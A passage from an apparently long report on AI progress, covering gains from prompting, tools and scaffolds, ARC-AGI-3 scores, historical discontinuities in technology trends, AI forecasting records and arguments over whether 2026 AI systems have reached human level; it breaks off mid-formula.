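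Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain of more than 5, and some had more than 20. Results ranged from 1, meaning no improvement, to more than 3,900 for InstructGPT's training. But that last figure measures how often people preferred the model's answers, which is what OpenAI had trained it to improve. The same training produced no improvement on many standard language tests.

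The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and researchers who introduce a technique may choose tests that favor it. The larger PaLM had also been trained on too little text for its size, which made step-by-step prompting look better. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they got smaller gains. A gain of 9 on mathematics is also less useful than nine times the training computation, which usually improves a model at many things at once.

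### Fine-tuning, tools and memory

Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much computation as the original training. One exception is Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific papers, using about 10% as much. Ordinary software for cleaning up text often deletes mathematical symbols, so the researchers took care to keep them. On two difficult tests of mathematics and science, the Minerva model with 8 billion parameters beat the original PaLM with 540 billion.

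A model can produce its own training material. In another experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, language models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, and software ran the solutions to check them. Fine-tuning on the correct ones improved the smallest model more than 22 times as much training computation would have, and it used only about 0.04% of the computation of the original training.

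A model can use tools for work that it does badly. Researchers fine-tuned a model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a question-answering system and a translator. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Having a translator did not make Toolformer significantly better at translation.

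OpenAI gave GPT-3 a web browser and fine-tuned it on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using one. On TruthfulQA, the browser and a system for picking the best of several answers helped a small model more than a 220-fold increase in training computation did. Larger versions of GPT-3 had done no better than guessing on this test. A high compute-equivalent gain can simply mean that extra training barely helped on the test used to measure it.

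Memory can take the form of a database. Before the model predicts the next token, the software looks up passages similar to the current text and passes them to the model. This let a model with 425 million parameters predict one collection of text better than a model with 7.5 billion, but it made almost no difference on two other collections.

A model can also build up a memory as it works. Voyager, a program that uses GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft, writes a short piece of code for each new skill and saves it in a library. Later it combines saved skills into more complicated ones. GPT-4's weights never change, but Voyager can do more at the end of a game than at the beginning.

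### More computation per answer

Another method is to let a model try a problem many times. In majority voting, the software collects the answers and submits the most common one. This works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model is right only 40% of the time, the correct answer will still usually win the vote as long as no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time.

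Sampling several answers from a model and choosing the most common one can add to the gains from prompting. On a set of school mathematics problems, Kojima and colleagues raised PaLM's score from 12.5% to 43.0% with step-by-step prompting, and to 70.1% when they added this vote.

Alternatively, a second model can choose the best attempt. OpenAI fine-tuned a copy of GPT-3 to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. A 6-billion-parameter model that made 100 attempts and submitted the highest-rated one did better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this method made each answer about 200 times as expensive.

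Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate, as they did for Codex, but they cannot produce an answer that the model would never give. They also help only if there is a way to recognise the right answer, which is easy when the answer is a program that software can run and much harder when it is a business plan.

### Scaffolds and coding agents

A scaffold combines these methods. It can break a job into parts, give each part to a copy of the model, save the results and send failed work back. With one scaffold from 2023, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 on a programming test, at about 80 times the usual cost per problem. Another connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the combined system could look up how to make a substance, write instructions for the equipment and carry out the synthesis. The benefit of the second scaffold can't be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, because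 no amount of training would let a language model operate a laboratory by itself.

Most early scaffolds were unreliable. In tests of whether AI agents could operate independently, the agents managed simple jobs such as finding a password in a set of files, but none could set up a Bitcoin wallet. Scaffolds became much more useful as the models improved.

Coding agents are the clearest recent case of a product being used for more than its original purpose. They combine a language model with a scaffold that lets it read and edit files, run commands and check the results. Anthropic released one, Claude Code, in early 2025 and expected developers to use it for programming. Developers soon used it for many other things, such as research and organising documents. In January 2026 the company responded with Cowork, a version for people who do not program.

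The change required little new technology, because much office work also consists of finding, reading and editing files. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has developed in a similar direction. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, describes an update to Codex's scaffold that made the agent faster at operating a computer. Its examples of what the model could do include filling in a tax form, formatting a legal document and looking for an apartment.

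*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that combines Codex's software with a freely available language model to play the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. The agent tries a few moves, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files it can consult later. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than to any single component.

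### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 measures unusually clearly what a scaffold adds, because ARC Prize tests the same model in two setups. In the standard setup, which is nearly the same for every company's models, only the notes a model writes carry over from one request to the next. The other setup, the Provider Adapter, uses features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it also preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that they fit in the context window.

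The standard setup is a little like solving a puzzle with a notepad but forgetting everything else after each turn. The table shows how much this affects scores. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
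| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapter improved scores and also lowered costs. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra's run cost about $26,000 in the standard setup and $17,000 with the adapter, because the model no longer had to work out the same things repeatedly.

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July 2026, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on ARC-AGI-3 despite having solved long-standing problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the two settings preserve reasoning and condense long histories. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

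The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* oversimplifies by crediting GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score to the scaffold (or "harness"). The scaffold supplies no rules or strategies for the games and mainly prevents the model's own reasoning from being lost. The models themselves have also improved, with scores in the standard setup rising from 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

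More scaffolding does not always help. One entrant in an ARC Prize competition built software that proposed several moves, scored them and favoured reversible ones when the model's confidence was low, but the entrant's best run had all these features switched off.

Models can now build part of the scaffold themselves. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, it made its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. The model designed these tools itself, in a coding environment that people had designed. That makes it harder to count everything outside the model as evidence for the design view.

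A finished model's range of abilities is therefore hard to judge from its purpose, or even from its test results. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers treat measurements of dangerous abilities as a lower bound and leave a safety margin, because someone may later find a better prompt or scaffold. Similarly, a model could fall short of human level when its developer releases it and reach that level months later with software from another company.

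### Why the starting model matters

But nearly all of these gains came from models that were already broad. AI Dungeon was a narrow product built on GPT-3, a broad model. Uuk and colleagues point out that users could not have adapted a truly narrow system in the same way. A face-recognition system, for example, produces nothing useful unless it receives an image, so no prompt would make it do arithmetic.

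The other methods have similar requirements. To use a tool, a model has to recognise when it needs one and interpret the result. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn this, just as small models gained nothing from step-by-step prompting. Deep Blue would still only play chess even if a scaffold gave it a memory and unlimited attempts.

Fine-tuning is a partial exception, because it changes the model itself. A developer could deliberately broaden a narrow network by continuing to train it on increasingly varied data. If the network eventually became general, most of its breadth would come from the new data, and the extra training would amount to a second pre-training.

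Coding agents are not clear evidence, either, that the first human-level AI will grow out of systems built for narrow tasks. People found uses for Claude Code that Anthropic had not expected, but only the product's intended use was narrow. Anthropic was already selling the underlying model as a general assistant.

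## How often progress has outrun trends and forecasts

If general ability emerged unexpectedly from a narrow system, it would probably break a trend or contradict a forecast. Past technologies show how often progress jumps ahead of its trend, and old predictions show how well people have foreseen progress in AI. But most records show only whether people got the timing right, while a "yes" to the forecasting question requires surprise about the kind of system that achieves the progress.

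### Measuring a jump

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, researchers measured discontinuities in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stands at 600, grows by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later. It has gained 200, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

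(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95

When a measure grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation can be done on its logarithm. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. The researchers also judged whether each jump clearly departed from the past trend, because a departure means little if the earlier data are sparse or noisy.

Nuclear weapons produced one of the clearest jumps. The usual measure of an explosive's strength is the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of it. In AI Impacts' data, this figure rose from 0.5 in the year 800 to 1.85 in 1942, or by about 0.115% a year. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500:

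ln(4,500 / 1.85) / 0.00115 − 3 ≈ 6,800 years

That assumes steady percentage growth. If the earlier trend had been a straight line, the discontinuity would be about 3.8 million years.

The choice of curve can also make a jump look much smaller. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with steady percentage growth in the size of British warships, it was around 400 years early. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on a curve that allows for this, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Likewise, someone who expects AI progress to accelerate will count fewer jumps than someone who extends a straight line.

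### Where the largest jumps came from

AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found a jump of more than ten years' progress in 20 of them. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes all ten, including nuclear weapons, the *Great Eastern*, two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first intercontinental missile, the George Washington Bridge and an Egyptian pyramid.

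Nuclear weapons were unusual in several ways. They used a form of energy that physicists had only recently discovered, and the chain reaction works only above a certain mass of material. By the time people understood that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The bombs were far more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives, but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power.

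The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a closer parallel to the by-product view. Ships had held the record for the fastest crossing, and they were getting faster only slowly. Aeroplanes were improving much faster, but they could not take the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When two British airmen did so, they crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, and the record jumped by about 350 years of progress at the previous rate. Planes had been improving gradually for 16 years, so someone following them could have foreseen a jump that would have astonished anyone following only ships. Grace makes the same point about missiles, whose speed and range people could have tracked in advance.

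In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a 2021 interview by Filan, Grace suggests that jumps in progress are likely when a technology has been improving at one job and somebody first uses it for another. Her example is "shmess", an imaginary game much like chess. If nobody wrote a shmess program until chess programs had improved for decades, the first shmess program could be very good immediately, because most of its skill would come from work on chess.

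Language models partly fit this pattern. Researchers improved next-word prediction for years before anyone seriously tried to use a single predictor for translating, summarizing and answering questions. The result could look sudden to people who followed only translation or only chatbots. However, the early GPT models did most jobs badly, although they could do many of them as soon as people tried.

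### What the figures can bound

AI Impacts found at least one large, clear jump in about 32% of the trends in the study. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so this figure can't show how often technology jumps in general. The share would probably have been lower in a random sample, so they describe their figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Even that is uncertain, because they had only short records for some trends and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

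Grace found an average of 0.001 large, clear jumps a year in each trend, which implies a chance of about 2% over 20 years. Yet such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in a trend, because each one involves a lot of progress in very little time. A particular milestone, such as human-level AI, is therefore more likely to fall inside a jump than a particular year is to contain one. For someone who is sure that AI will reach human level eventually, 14% is a more relevant starting point than 2%, though the selection of trends probably makes it too high.

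Jumps were also more common in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps of over ten years per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. Famous inventions often produced no large jump. Penicillin, for instance, didn't bring US syphilis deaths down more than ten years ahead of trend, because treatment was already improving quickly.

A jump was often the start of faster growth. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the pyramid that broke the height record in about 2650 BC was the first of five record-breaking pyramids in about a century. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a sudden gain would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

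### Chess ratings and image recognition

Only two of the 38 trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

The other trend was the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin, which led much of the field to adopt deep learning. AI Impacts found that AlexNet's error rate was only a few years ahead of the trend, but the contest had begun in 2010, so there was hardly any trend to compare it with.

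This method also leaves out how a system achieved its error rate. AlexNet's type of system was a bigger surprise than its winning score, because most earlier entrants had relied on image features that people designed by hand. The two AI trends each measure skill at a single task, so neither could have shown a sudden increase in the range of tasks a system could do.

Chess is evidence against the common belief that AI passes quickly from below human level to far above it. In the interview with Filan, Grace says chess programs took roughly 50 years to get from amateur level to superhuman level. In the video game StarCraft, AI took about 21 years to cross the range of human skill. AI has progressed much faster in mathematics. In 2020, GPT-3 still made mistakes adding three-digit numbers, and six years later AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century.

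### Why AI might be an exception

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts reviewed the reasons to expect a larger jump from AI than from other technologies. Besides the arguments from evolution and from a single simple algorithm, three others bear on this question. AI Impacts found none of them convincing but considered the matter open.

The study of past trends leaves out measures that go from zero to a positive number. When a company makes the first of a new kind of scooter, the number of those scooters goes from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress. Every new thing does this, so AI Impacts treats such cases separately. The breadth of AI systems may be such a measure, because for decades the number of useful jobs a system could do without being built for them was close to zero. The low rate of jumps in established trends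 is therefore weak evidence about how that number would first rise.

As the first of a new class of technology, AGI might start at a high level on something important. AI Impacts replies that people would usually have been pursuing the same goal in other ways. A trait that transformed the economy would also cause a jump in some older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and such jumps are rare. The early language models support this reply, because their breadth appeared quickly but their work took years to become good enough to be valuable.

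Uneven skills could make progress sudden when machines replace people. To replace a human driver, a car has to be good enough at every part of driving. By then it may be much better than people at some parts, such as noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when such cars become common. AI Impacts objects that this should happen whenever one technology replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. People also use machines for part of a job before the machines can do all of it, as drivers do with computer navigation. That works less well for skills such as quick reactions, because a driver can't benefit from a computer's reactions while still doing the steering.

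**Payoff thresholds.** Gradual improvement can bring a sudden payoff, as when boats first become good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts uses an example about guns to show that value for money need not jump as well. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the new gun would be so expensive that its value for money would hardly change. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they were far more powerful than earlier weapons but not clearly better value for money.

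This answer assumes that people know where the threshold is, since manufacturers won't spend heavily to reach a speed if they don't know it matters. Developers may not know where the threshold is for an ability that arises as a by-product, such as GPT-3's limited ability to write programs. The payoff argument is therefore stronger for unplanned abilities than for technology in general, but it still doesn't make a large jump likely.

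### Forecasts of test scores

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group paid forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests. The table compares the forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
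| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both outside the range that the forecasters considered 90% likely. They had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was optimistic. He also paid a group with a strong forecasting record about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. The June 2022 result was already higher than about three-quarters of the outcomes they considered possible for that year.

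The forecasters may have missed a change in method as well as the speed of progress. The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva, which used step-by-step reasoning and majority voting. Researchers had not yet reported MATH results with either technique when the forecasters made their predictions, so forecasters who extended the trend in scores achieved without them had no data on how much they could help.

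Forecasters can learn from such mistakes. In July 2022 Steinhardt made new predictions for the following year, which he reviews in *AI forecasting two years in*. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Both were close to the middle of what he expected.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, some experts and others "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. One question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-level performance by July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters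 gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

These participants were too optimistic about green energy, so they were not simply cautious about technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Across all the questions with known answers, individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. So although trends can break, forecasters who ignore them will usually do worse.

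By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had become better at forecasting scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's predictions with the results a year later. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software, they expected 88% and the best system got 80.9%. They were furthest off on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

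These forecasters were unusual, though. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their good results may be due to who took part as well as to better methods.

### The surprises of 2026

In 2026 AI again outpaced many forecasts. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, the length of software task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled person. In a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

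Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, also underestimated progress in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that her January forecast of the time horizon at a 50% success rate already looked clearly too conservative by early March. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By mid-year she thought this prediction was wrong too, though the case turned out to be more ambiguous than she first assumed.

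Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, two months later, working with the company's AI model Claude.

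Only 17 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). Their median date was December 2035, and they gave a chance of more than a quarter to a date before 2030. The question required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge guided Claude's work, so the Riemann proof would not clearly meet those conditions.

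But the surprise went beyond that one question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, calls the announcement a huge surprise even after the year's earlier results. Only six weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts solving open problems.

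### Predictions that came too early

Progress has also fallen short of forecasts. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. The first driverless taxi service open to the public began in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. In 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but no Tesla made the trip by then.

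In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects self-driving cars to become nearly universal eventually, but thinks companies will have to expand city by city and deal with one set of regulations after another. A self-driving car also has to handle rare events on the first try, while a model writing a proof can make a thousand attempts and submit the one that works.

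AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists other predictions that failed, including that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. By September 2026 the site had counted one success among five settled predictions. It deliberately collects the loudest claims, so this is not a fair sample of forecasts. It does show that prominent people in the industry have overestimated progress, while careful forecasters have underestimated it.

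Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise and overestimated how quickly it would be used in the physical world. But use does not always lag behind ability. The forecasters Epoch AI assessed expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Software can reach paying customers without a new factory or a safety permit, so it may spread more like a chatbot than a self-driving car.

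### When people expect human-level AI

AI researchers' forecasts have moved towards earlier dates, mostly between 2022 and 2023. In a 2016 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In a similar survey in 2022, the date was 2060. When Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it moved to 2047. Respondents also gave a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2027.

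*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers' shift to a 2047 forecast for AGI does not reflect real learning. People have long tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years in the future, and 2047 was 24 years away when the forecast was made. But researchers had put AGI 45 years away in 2016, so they were not following that habit then.

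The answers also depended on things that should not matter. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI in about 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in about 74. Respondents gave dates about a decade earlier when asked for the year the chance would reach 50% than when asked for the chance by a given year. These large differences suggest that many respondents had no settled view.

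Other forecasters changed their minds sooner. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) reports that the Metaculus community put AGI about 50 years away in 2020. By late 2024 it gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2031, even though its definition was demanding and included robotics. Leaders of AI companies were suggesting dates two to five years away, but they have an interest in making AGI sound close.

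The expert panel of spring 2026 defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of the 80%. Both groups answered before the mathematical results of the autumn.

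Those results changed some minds. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who had argued for timelines of several decades, remains more cautious. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that self-improving AI would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

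Forecasters can agree about test scores and still disagree by a decade or more about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI attributes much of the disagreement between Erdil and Eli Lifland, a forecaster who expects it sooner, to how much they think benchmarks show about progress towards replacing human workers. Past accuracy has not settled the matter, because people in the 2025 survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as everyone else.

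### Surprise about the kind of system

Almost all of these forecasters were predicting when AI would reach a certain level, and any kind of system could count. A participant in the 2022 tournament could have been right about the date of the Olympiad gold medal but wrong about how AI would win it. General reasoning models won gold first, although it would have been natural to expect a specialised system to do so after Google DeepMind's reached the silver-medal standard in 2024.

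The two errors can be separated. The probability someone gives to an outcome is the chance of the date multiplied by the chance of the kind of system, given that date:

p(date and kind) = p(date) × p(kind | date)

Superforecasters gave the date a probability of 2.3%. Measured like a language model's loss, the surprise was log₂(1 / 0.023), or about 5.4 bits. The published results contain no forecast of whether general language models would be the winners, but if the superforecasters had given them a hypothetical 20% chance, their win would have added another 2.3 bits.

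This makes it hard to use the forecasting record as evidence that general ability came as a surprise. Perhaps forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and the Olympiad because they didn't expect a text predictor to become good at mathematics. They may equally have expected this but thought it would take longer. Forecasters' written reasons could help distinguish these explanations, but only a few dozen of the 421 participants in the 2025 survey gave any.

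Better evidence comes from people who wrote about methods in advance, and they disagreed. Drexler and Hanson expected AI to consist of many specialised parts, while Ngo expected skills to carry over between tasks and OpenAI was betting on scale. These essays show that the success of a single broad model surprised some informed people and not others, but they don't show what most researchers expected, because people who publish long arguments about AI aren't representative of the field.

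In the AAAI survey of 2025, a rare case where researchers asked a larger group about the method, most respondents doubted that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI. If a scaled-up language model does reach human level first, the method will surprise many of them, but the system's breadth hardly will, because they already knew in 2025 that language models could handle many kinds of tasks.

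Forecasters could record such expectations with little extra work. Besides asking when AI will reach human level, they could ask people to divide 100% among the kinds of system that might get there first: a language model with more training, a world model, a network of specialised agents, or a system built for some narrower purpose. The probability given to the last option would be a direct forecast of a "yes" to this report's question. If that probability was low and such a system then got there first, people could tell from the forecasts that it was a surprise, rather than having to infer it from old essays.

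## Whether the AI systems of 2026 have reached human level

The fourth condition for a "yes" is that the line of systems that began with a narrow purpose reaches human level first. Unless language models have already reached it, another kind of system could still get there first.

### The case that they have

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was very slow by modern standards but could be called general-purpose because people could program it for many jobs. Their main evidence was that a language model can attempt any task a user can describe, whereas older systems that had learned many tasks could do only the ones their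 engineers had thought of.

Agüera y Arcas later connected this to next-word prediction. He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Some people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but Agüera y Arcas thinks language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

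This is a strong statement of the by-product view, but it is about generality, which does not imply human-level ability, since the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

Four researchers at the University of California San Diego went further in a 2026 *Nature* comment, arguing that if individual people have general intelligence, current language models do too. According to the university's own account, by Johnson, they think it would be unfair to require a machine to know everything or master every field, since no person does. They don't require a body either, and point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

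They sort the evidence into three levels:

1. **Turing test.** The system can read, write and hold a conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.
2. **Expert.** It can win Olympiad gold medals, solve doctoral-level problems in several fields and reason competently about practical matters.
3. **Superhuman.** It makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

The researchers thought that models had reached the first two levels and that the third was unnecessary because few people reach it. The proofs of late 2026 arguably put AI at the third level in mathematics. But the argument relies on exams and contests designed for people. Someone who wins an Olympiad medal can usually learn a new job over several months, but it isn't safe to assume the same of a machine.

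Company leaders have made bolder claims with less argument. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. Gary Marcus accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Forrester thinks Marcus's own standard is too high, because some of the abilities he asks for look more like superintelligence.

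### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is a single human level to reach. People often imagine a scale with narrow AI at the bottom, human-level AI in the middle and superintelligence at the top. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, predicted in 2005 that narrow AI would "continue to become less narrow" until it had humanlike abilities. Building on the philosopher Susan Schneider's work, Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that AI is more likely to be a "strange intelligence", one that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

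Anyone who wants to rank such a system against people has to decide how much each ability counts:

overall score = Σ (weight of each task × score on that task)

Suppose an AI system scores 100 at mathematics and 20 at running a shop, and a person scores 50 at both. If the tasks count equally, the AI averages 60 and the person 50. If running a shop counts twice as much as mathematics, the AI's average falls to about 47, below the person's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any choice of weights is arbitrary. The weights stop mattering only when the AI is at least as good as people at every task, which is why the strictest definitions of human-level AI are also the clearest.

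This account weakens arguments both for and against the claim that the AI systems of 2026 have reached human level. A single absurd mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. An excellent result on one kind of test also does not show that a system has the other abilities a person with that result would have.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would also give up the division into narrow and general AI, since every intelligence is narrow in some ways. That goes further than the forecasting question requires. They accept that chess programs are much narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, and this is enough to distinguish Deep Blue from GPT-3. The word "first" is a more serious problem, because two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about which system reached human level first, unless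 they had agreed beforehand on the tasks and how to weight them.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. It scores AI on ten abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

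| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

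Each ability is made up of smaller ones. Reasoning, for instance, includes 4 points for working out the rule behind a set of examples and 1 for planning. GPT-5 lost reasoning points for working out rules and for adapting to feedback. Both models lost 4 points on retrieval because they often made things up.

The models scored worst on storing new memories. In a typical test, the system must recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, or format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed that week. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers hide this weakness by letting models take very long inputs, so that a model can reread its history instead of remembering it. They consider this too inefficient for work that builds on days or weeks of experience.

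The total depends heavily on the weight given to each ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the psychological theory supplies the list of abilities, but people still have to choose the weights and adapt the tests to machines. If storing memories counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 44.

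Adding up the points also allows strengths to make up for weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses a family of averages that penalise uneven abilities:

M(p) = ((1/10) Σ xᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

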